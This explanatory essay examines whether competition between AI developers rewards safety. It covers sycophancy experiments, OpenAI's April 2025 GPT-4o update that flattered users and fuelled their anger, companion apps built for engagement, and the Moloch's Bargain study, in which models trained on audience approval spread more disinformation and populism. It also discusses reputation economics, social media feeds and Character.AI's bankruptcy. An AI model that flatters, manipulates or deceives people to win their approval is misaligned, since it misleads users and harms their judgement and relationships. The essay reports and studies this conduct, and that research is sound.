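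Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering replies in points on a seven-point scale.

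| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
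| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred and trusted the flattering version. For the real quarrels, they rated its replies about 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to return, but they were 10% less willing to make amends. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a letter to the other person, in which half of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the AI less, but its flattery influenced their judgement just as much.

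Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference for approval may therefore be a dislike of criticism, and a chatbot that disagreed tactfully might lose fewer users. The participants also only said they would return. None of them had to choose between two products, and nobody checked months later whether they had made up with the other person.

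A single conversation is weak evidence of lasting harm, but users and companies often choose a chatbot after a similarly short trial. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their experiments support part of that conclusion by showing that users can prefer a flattering chatbot on first impression. They do not show how many users a more candid chatbot would lose, or whether some would come back after becoming dissatisfied with the flattering one.

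### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI chose a flattering model based on such first impressions in April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

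A new version of ChatGPT, known inside OpenAI as HH, did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees said in a New York Times report that Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise. But OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company had to weigh good results against the impressions of a few experts. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well.

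OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions included in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch, even when trials with users went well.

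This is strong evidence that short-term measurements can override a warning, but weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI did not mention a rival in either of its explanations. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report, the share of users who returned each day and each week became a key measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily in this way gained little on internal tests of science or reasoning, so the method mainly made the model more popular. The same article reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, referred to user signals of this kind in a memo. That connects the method to the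 contest with Google, although it does not show that Google's progress caused the April update.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which suggests that companies can correct flattery quickly when it is obvious. The small trial missed a problem that became clear once everybody had the model, and some of OpenAI's most vocal users disliked the update, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. A milder version that embarrassed nobody might have stayed in place, with the same good metrics.

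Some other users protested when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). An earlier protest had saved the model, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate, so the company was risking little. But most users take whichever model a product gives them, so that small share does not mean that few people like flattery.

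### Companion apps and advertising

Companion apps sell the conversation itself, so they have more reason than work assistants to prolong it. When a user says goodbye, an app might sound hurt or hint that it has something exciting to tell them. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, such a reply raises p just when the thoughtful self has decided to leave.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, accepts that companies may have an incentive to maximise engagement at the expense of users' wellbeing. It separates the harms that researchers have observed from those they infer. The observed harms include emotional reliance among some heavy users and unsafe replies in conversations about mental health. Manipulation to keep people engaged is mostly an inferred harm, based on companies' incentives and on studies of manipulative design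 in other products. The review treats the inferred harms as hypotheses to test, not as settled harms to the population.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers may wrong their users even without harming them. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in the interests of someone who depends on the fiduciary's judgement. Lange thinks developers take on a similar duty when they design an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user, and that this duty is stricter for a companion app than for an office tool. A developer has a conflict of loyalty if engagement or retention shapes how it trains the assistant. Lange thinks competition offers limited protection because users cannot inspect the training or verify that the system is working in their interests, so they may not know when they have a reason to leave.

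Advertising could add to that conflict, although competition at first delayed it at OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Altman told staff to put off work on advertising and other projects while they improved ChatGPT. A company that fears losing users has some reason to hold back a feature they may dislike, but OpenAI introduced advertising in early 2026, only a couple of months later.

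OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements from influencing ChatGPT's answers protects a user who asks which mattress to buy, but it would not stop the company from choosing between two versions of a model by how many people return the next day. Its promise not to optimise for time spent would not prevent this either, because someone can return every day for two minutes. OpenAI could therefore keep both promises and still repeat the mistake it made with GPT-4o, so its new tests for sycophancy are the more relevant protection. This does not show that advertising has made ChatGPT more flattering.

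### Training on an audience's approval

Companies that use AI models to write for the public also compete for approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens to a model when its developer trains it to win that competition. El and Zou presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played an audience of 20 characters, who commented on both messages and chose one.

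El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before that message. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member had said about the two messages. These comments can teach the model which parts of a message worked, which it can't learn from votes alone.

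They then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 1,024 new items for each task. An even contest would give each side 50%. In sales, Llama won 56.3% of the choices after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9% after text feedback, while Qwen hardly improved. In elections, the trained models won between 52.4% and 54.9%. On social media, they won between 52.4% and 57.5%, and the highest figure was for Qwen after text feedback.

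GPT-4o judged whether the messages contained several kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the percentage of messages that it flagged.

| Behaviour | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
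| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

El and Zou's best-known figures are relative increases. They report that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gain means that Qwen won 57.5% of the choices instead of 50%, and the disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. They also report a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27.

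Some of these figures also come from different versions of the models. El and Zou pair the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the version of Llama that made that gain showed only a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, they combine Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. The social media figures all come from a single version of Qwen. Misbehavior also did not always rise with success. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its sales barely changed, and Llama won more approval on social media while its disinformation fell.

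El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence. Populist language increased again in all four combinations of model and training method. Misrepresentation also increased, but in three of the four the rise was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the judge. Disinformation in elections did not rise on average, encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, and disinformation on social media rose in only one combination. The populism result is therefore the most reliable. It is also the most relevant to the claim about division, although it concerns the models' writing and not its effect on readers.

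The automated judge measured something narrower than its labels suggest. For disinformation, it looked for numbers or statistics that were missing from the source, such as a death toll of 80 when the article had reported at least 78. It would therefore miss a false accusation that contained no number, and would flag a true statistic taken from elsewhere. For populism, it looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which many candidates use sincerely. People who checked 100 of the judge's decisions agreed with 88. That is good agreement for a common behaviour such as populism, but when a behaviour appears in only 1% or 2% of messages, a few errors can create or hide a large relative increase.

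The simulated audience is a larger problem. Its members, who included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, could not discover that a phone case was not silicone, return it and buy from someone else next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. They also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the one from the trained version of Llama in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. But only 38 people made those choices, so the answers were less independent than El and Zou's statistics assume. The participants also said which product they would be more likely to buy, without spending any money. The test shows that training made the pitches more appealing to people, but it does not show that false claims were the reason.

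El and Zou also did not vary the number of competitors, so their experiment is better evidence about the training signal than about competition. Its most useful finding for the claim about immediate satisfaction is that models rewarded in training for being liked did not reliably stay truthful, even when instructed to.

Developers can restrict such training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. A campaign that wanted a more persuasive model could still train an open-weight one, as El and Zou did with Qwen and Llama.

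## The argument that markets reward safety and reliability

The studies of flattery measured first impressions, but businesses usually buy AI systems for repeated use. Defenders of competition argue that these buyers learn which systems are reliable. For example, staff at a hospital that buys a system to write up doctors' notes will use it thousands of times and see many of its mistakes. The hospital can switch suppliers when the contract ends, and other hospitals will ask how the system performed before they buy one. A supplier that skimps on testing saves money at first but loses those sales later, so even a supplier that cares only about profit has a reason to be careful.

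### Reputation as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of lost sales is strong enough to make firms deliver the quality they promise. They assumed that managers care only about money and that no court enforces promises about quality. Buyers can recognise the worst goods before paying, but can judge anything better only by using it. A firm can therefore charge for high quality and deliver something poor. If it does, every buyer finds out before the next purchase and never trusts the firm again.

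Let H be the profit that an honest firm makes in each period, C the larger profit it would make in one period of cheating, and r the interest rate. Honest profits that continue forever are worth H/r today, and the cheat's single profit is worth C/(1 + r). Honesty pays better as long as

C/H < (1 + r)/r.

At an interest rate of 5%, the firm stays honest unless one period of cheating would bring in more than 21 times its usual profit. Its future profits work like a deposit that a builder forfeits if the work is bad.

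Fierce competition can destroy this bond. If rivals push the price of good work down to its cost, H is zero and any gain from cheating is worth taking. Buyers who foresee this refuse to pay for quality they can't check, so nobody supplies it even though people want it. Klein and Leffler conclude that prices above the competitive level can protect quality. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

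If a developer's customers leave, it loses the revenue it earns above the costs it could avoid by closing down. It can't recover the billions it has already spent on training a model, so it may lose money overall, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, and still have a great deal to lose if customers go. It would have much less to lose if a price war brought prices down to the cost of running the chips.

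The race for capability can weaken the bond too. Suppose H is 10 and C is 30. The firm then cheats only if r is above 50%. But a firm should discount future profits for the risk of never receiving them as well as for interest. With interest at 5% and a 30% chance in each period of losing its market to a better model, it should discount the future as if r were 50%, and any higher chance would make cheating more profitable.

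### Quality that buyers cannot see

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers recognise bad quality after using a product once, and they tell everyone. Klein and Leffler note that a firm needs a larger profit margin to keep it honest if new customers haven't heard about its past or old ones forget. Rogerson (1981) studied reputation among buyers who may misjudge a product even after using it. Buyers can't judge the quality of what economists call a credence good even afterwards, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. MacLeod reviewed research on enforcing incomplete contracts and finds that how well repeat purchase works as a safeguard depends heavily on the kind of good or service.

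Buyers can judge some qualities of an AI system more easily than others. They can compare prices and speed before signing a contract, and can see within a week whether the code a model writes will run. A security hole in that code may stay hidden for years. A buyer may never learn whether the model would ignore its instructions in some rare situation, because the situation may never arise for that buyer.

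George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), named after an American term for bad used cars, explains what can happen when buyers can't judge quality before they buy. Suppose a careful AI system costs 80 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer, while a careless one costs 30 and is worth 50. If half the systems on sale are careful and buyers can't tell which, they will pay no more than 75, the average value. The careful suppliers can't cover their costs, so they leave the market or stop being careful. Buyers realise this and pay only 50.

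Reputation is also a weaker incentive when customers are slow to discover cheating. In the earlier example, suppose the cheating firm earns 30 in every period until its customers find out. At 5% interest, honesty is still more profitable if they take eight periods to find out, but not if they take nine. At 20% interest, three periods are enough to make cheating more profitable.

Defenders of markets can answer that buyers will demand outside audits and published tests when they can't judge a system themselves. That helps if the tests measure the right thing. Minimum legal standards also help, by limiting how much a firm can save by cheating. If such a standard cut C from 30 to 20, the firm would stay honest at any discount rate below 100%, rather than below 50%. A market that relies on reputation may therefore work better with some regulation.

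### What business customers check

Large companies come closest to the buyers that Klein and Leffler describe. They can try a model on last month's work before signing a contract and give part of the work to a rival developer. Mowshowitz suggests that customers' dislike of several Claude releases may have slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026, but customers can dislike a model for reasons other than safety.

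Consumers can also react quickly when a fault is obvious, as OpenAI found before it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

Business customers mostly test whether a system does their own work well. A bank doesn't want a model that invents account balances or reveals one client's details to another, so competition for banks should reduce both faults. The same bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger write malware, and it may dislike the refusals if they hinder its own security staff. Reliability for the customer and safety for the public overlap when the same fault harms both, such as when an agent deletes files it was supposed to protect, but not when the harm falls only on third parties.

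Revenue figures can't establish whether markets reward safety and reliability, because they don't show if customers paid for fewer mistakes or for a model that can do harder work.

### Liability and insurance

Liability can make a developer pay for harm to people who never bought its product, but only up to what the company owns. Insurance can provide money beyond that limit. Insurers can also add expertise, because they pay for accidents and so have reason to inspect AI systems and charge more to cover riskier ones. A hospital that could not judge a model's safety itself could use the price of insuring it as a guide.

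Insurers have begun both to cover losses from AI and to exclude them. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional wording that lets them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business whose policy has such an exclusion must bear the loss itself, which gives it a reason to demand safer systems or a guarantee from the developer. But its insurer has no reason to check how safe the system is.

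All of these mechanisms work poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million a year on a test that removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident. The accident would destroy the developer's business, which is worth $200 million, and do $10 billion of damage to other people. Skipping the test saves the developer $1 million a year but costs it an average of $200,000 a year and everyone else an average of $10 million a year. Most developers that skipped the test would go decades without an accident, and during that time they would look as reliable as the developers that ran it. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no customers or courts to punish anyone.

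### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders argue that a careful company can also lead its rivals to be more careful. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". If one developer adopts a good safety practice and still succeeds, customers, employees and governments can ask why its rivals don't do the same, and the rivals then adopt the practice to keep up. The argument also gives Anthropic a reason to build frontier models, since rivals would probably pay less attention to a company that had fallen behind.

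Written safety frameworks are the usual example. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three frameworks link safeguards to the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

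The order of publication fits Anthropic's account, but companies were also under pressure from governments. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Imitation and political pressure probably both contributed, and the dates alone don't show how much each mattered.

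A framework is also fairly cheap to copy. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them later, so two similar documents may lead to very different amounts of testing. A delayed release would be better evidence because it costs the company sales. Imitation can also lower standards. If a respected developer weakens a promise and loses no customers, its rivals learn that they can do the same. The race to the top is therefore most believable for inexpensive practices that outsiders can see, and least believable for expensive precautions inside a laboratory.

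### Competition among biased advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a market in which every AI system is biased can still serve users well if the systems are biased in different directions.

In their model, a user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world, as when a doctor chooses a treatment without being sure which disease a patient has. The user has some information, and the AI systems have more. Each provider first fixes how its system will respond in any conversation, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. The user knows how each system behaves, decides how to question them, and then acts. The providers all care about what the user does and how it turns out, but each has its own aims.

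The central condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to the user's. Write u(a, y) for how good action a is for the user when the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for how good it is for provider i. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

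The number ε measures how far the best mix is from the user's aims. No single provider has to share those aims, and nobody has to calculate the mix or know its weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. In an illustration with invented numbers, three companies each make one drug and sponsor one system. Each system scores a prescription by its benefit to the patient and adds three points if the drug is its sponsor's.

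| Drug prescribed | Benefit to the patient | Value to A's system | Value to B's system | Value to C's system | Average of the three systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Each system prefers its sponsor's drug, so a doctor who relied on only one might get bad advice. But the average is exactly one point above the patient's benefit for every drug, so setting c to −1 makes the match perfect and ε zero.

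Suppose the systems' answers lead the doctor to prescribe drug A. Any company could replace its system with an honest one that shows her that drug B is better. Company A would lose two points by doing this, but Company B would gain four and Company C would gain one. The average gain is one point, which is also the patient's gain. So at least one company gains from honesty whenever the patient could do better, and prescribing A can't be a Nash equilibrium.

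Collina and colleagues prove this result for three kinds of user. One consults every system and makes the best possible use of their answers. If a perfectly aligned system could have shown her the best action, she does at most 2ε worse than she would have with that system, whichever equilibrium the providers reach.

A less calculating user honestly tells each system how good she currently thinks each option is, and usually picks good options but sometimes makes mistakes. She also does nearly as well as possible if the conversations are long enough and her information overlaps with the systems', which roughly means that what she knows is less useful to someone who already knows what the systems know.

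The last user tries every system, then signs up with the one that serves her best, as a hospital might after a trial. She loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned system, and this time the proof needs no assumption about what each party knows.

They then tested whether a mix of biased systems can come closer to a person's views than any single system does. In a test based on ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they had the model GPT-4.1 mini stand in for the user by judging 1,000 cases as an everyday person with common sense. They created 100 imperfect copies of this stand-in by rewording the instructions, and the best weighted mix had about 52% less error than the best single copy.

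For MovieLens, a database of film ratings, the target was the average rating people had given each film. The best mix of systems reduced the error by about 71% when the weights had to add up to 1, and by 75% when they could add up to any total. An unweighted average did worse than the best single system. The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains answers to survey questions from Americans and from nine language models. The best mix of models again matched individual people better than any one model did.

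These results support the condition but provide little evidence about competition. The ETHICS copies all ran on one company's model and differed because of wording, not rival business interests. Collina and colleagues also simulated small games in which five or six providers competed for a user. Adding a second provider usually helped the user a great deal, and she never did worse than the theory predicted. But every provider in those games could see exactly what it would gain by changing its system.

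Shared biases are a more serious problem. Suppose every provider gains three points when a user keeps chatting past midnight and nothing when she goes to bed. Any weighted mix of their aims then contains the full three points. The best constant is 1.5, which leaves ε at 1.5, so the guarantee allows the user to lose up to three points. If a provider gains only from the use of its own chatbot, a rival that cares at all about the user's sleep would rather she went to bed than stayed up with a competitor, but one that cares only about getting her to use its own chatbot has nothing to gain from telling her to stop.

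Random errors cancel more easily, but there may be too few developers today for this to happen. Collina and colleagues consider providers that all aim at the user's interests but make independent errors. With ten possible actions and ten states of the world, their formula requires 415 models to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the plain average is within 0.1 of the user's aims on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer might be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case. But developers train on similar data with similar methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

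The model also assumes that users know how each system behaves and can work out which would serve them best. Buyers of a credence good can't do that. The providers in the model want to influence what users do, while most AI companies mainly want users to pay them rather than a competitor. Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylised and want future work to relax its assumptions about users and providers.

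The guarantee does not cover harm to other people. If the user is a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers, a system that is perfectly aligned in the model's sense will help. Competition that brings users closer to such a system makes the public less safe. The hospital is protected because every provider shares a bias against helping with the crime, and one provider without that bias could be enough to remove the protection.

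### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a platform where people talk with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Customers who avoid companies whose products cause harm would have had good reason to leave Character.AI.

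Users did not leave Character.AI en masse right after the first widely reported lawsuit, in October 2024. The platform had grown to 20 million monthly users by February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) report later figures from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams.

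| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million (February 2025) | 12 million (October 2026 filing) |
| Subscription revenue per month | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million (August 2026) |
| Advertising revenue per month | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August 2026) |
| Computing costs per month | $13.8 million (2024) | $7.0 million (average, January to August 2026) |

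The number of users fell by 40%, if both figures count them the same way. But the company had turned many of them away itself. After pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits, it announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). The declaration doesn't show how many of the eight million lost users left by choice. It gives average use as about two hours a day, though that figure may date from before the ban.

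The company still had paying customers. PYMNTS puts its annualised revenue at about $30 million in mid-2025, or $2.5 million a month, mostly from subscriptions. In August 2026, subscriptions alone brought in slightly more than $2.5 million, helped by extra marketing. The company was earning more from a smaller audience, with most of the growth coming from advertising.

Character.ai's costs were much too high for its revenue. In the first eight months of 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August. Even at that level and without any legal bills, it would have lost about $4 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its legal costs a contributing cause of the bankruptcy but thought the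 business was unsustainable even without them.

The lawsuits probably did more damage by cutting off new money. Investors often cover a young company's losses for years, as they have for larger AI developers, but Rijo reports that legal and regulatory trouble drove them away from Character.AI. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company had settled the families' cases earlier in the year for an undisclosed amount, so the direct cost of the lawsuits is unknown.

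The case therefore suggests that liability encourages safety more than reputation among customers does. Lawsuits and political pressure changed what Character.AI offered to children and made investors wary, while many users kept talking and paying. A similar app owned by a richer company might have survived the same losses. Character.AI's investors still lost heavily. They had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, but the winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The platform is to stay open under its new owner.

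## What experiments on social media feeds have found

The main example behind the claim that competition divides the public is social media. Critics say that platforms competing for attention chose software that promotes hostile posts, and that years of reading those posts led people to despise their political opponents. Researchers have tested separately whether feeds amplify hostile posts, whether they change people's opinions, and whether they increase dislike of the other side, known as affective polarisation. The evidence that feeds amplify hostile posts is much stronger than the evidence that they increase affective polarisation.

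### From predicted reactions to a ranked feed

Someone who opens Facebook, TikTok or X, known as Twitter until July 2023, has far more posts waiting than they will ever read. An engagement-ranked feed starts with the posts they are most likely to react to. A model trained on past behaviour predicts the chance of each kind of reaction to each post. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The platform multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

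score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Here pᵢ is the predicted chance of reaction i, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives it. The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed.

The weights strongly affect which posts a feed shows. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27, and the feed has to choose between two posts. The chances in the table are invented.

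| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend explains how to apply for a school place | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235 |
| A stranger calls the reader's party a gang of traitors | 2% | 3% | 0.02 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.83 |

The insult scores three and a half times as high as the friend's post, although the reader would say the friend's post was more worthwhile. If a reply counted the same as a like, the friend's post would score higher, at 0.105 to 0.05. The insult scores higher once a reply counts for more than 3.2 likes. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants to promote insults. If the reader then replies to object, the model learns to predict more replies of that kind and selects more insults.

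Facebook may have made this mistake with good intentions. In a post titled "Bringing People Closer Together", it announced that its ranking would give more weight to comments and reactions, which it considered deeper forms of engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) reports that posts about political opponents drew especially many comments and reactions, above all "angry" reactions.

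A company can also change the weights to reduce the harm. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. X had recently multiplied the value of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and by Bier's own figure, ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. In the example, that change would raise the friend's score to about 2.1 and put the insult second.

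### Which posts the ranking amplifies

A feed may be full of angry posts because the ranking favors them or because the user chose to follow angry accounts. To separate these causes, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the ten tweets at the top of each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants then judged all of these tweets in shuffled order.

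In the ranked feeds, 46% of political tweets expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents and 62% expressed anger, compared with 38% and 52% in the chronological feeds. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. The ranking therefore amplified hostility, but people were already getting a lot of it from accounts they followed. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because users find some of those accounts through the ranked feed.

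Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers usually vary). But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For politics, the ranking therefore matched what users did better than what they said they wanted.

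Tweets from the reader's political opponents made up a larger share of political tweets in the ranked feeds (16%) than in the chronological ones (11%). By contrast, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) reports that, for 51 participants on the far left, Twitter amplified tweets from far-left friends by about 22%, with a margin of error from 5% to 43%. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether ranked feeds isolate people from opposing views, and a feed that includes those views can still be hostile.

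Epstein and colleagues studied values instead of hostility. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for others. They then used a language model to label the values in posts from accounts the users followed, and checked which of these posts X promoted. They measured agreement between the users' values and the values X promoted on a scale from −1, where the two rankings are exactly reversed, to 1, where they are identical.

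| Compared with users' stated values | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking amplified, all users | −0.15 |
| Values that X's ranking amplified, Democrats | −0.23 |
| Values that X's ranking amplified, Republicans | −0.04 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but X then tended to select the posts that least reflected those values. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, the figure was again clearly negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans.

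Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Participants liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. If X treats an indignant reply as a strong sign of interest, it will show the user more posts that provoke indignation. This explanation fits the weights, but there is little evidence for it. The study had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% were replies, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs to be tested with an experiment. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since that was not true of likes and reposts.

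### Changes in opinion

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that a feed can change what people think about an issue without making them dislike anyone. The researchers ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's help. X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Beforehand, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment shows the effects of both turning the ranking on and turning it off.

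| Share of participants who | Stayed chronological | Turned ranking on | Stayed ranked | Turned ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Turning the ranking on moved people towards conservative positions and led them to give higher priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Turning it off didn't change people's positions or priorities. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

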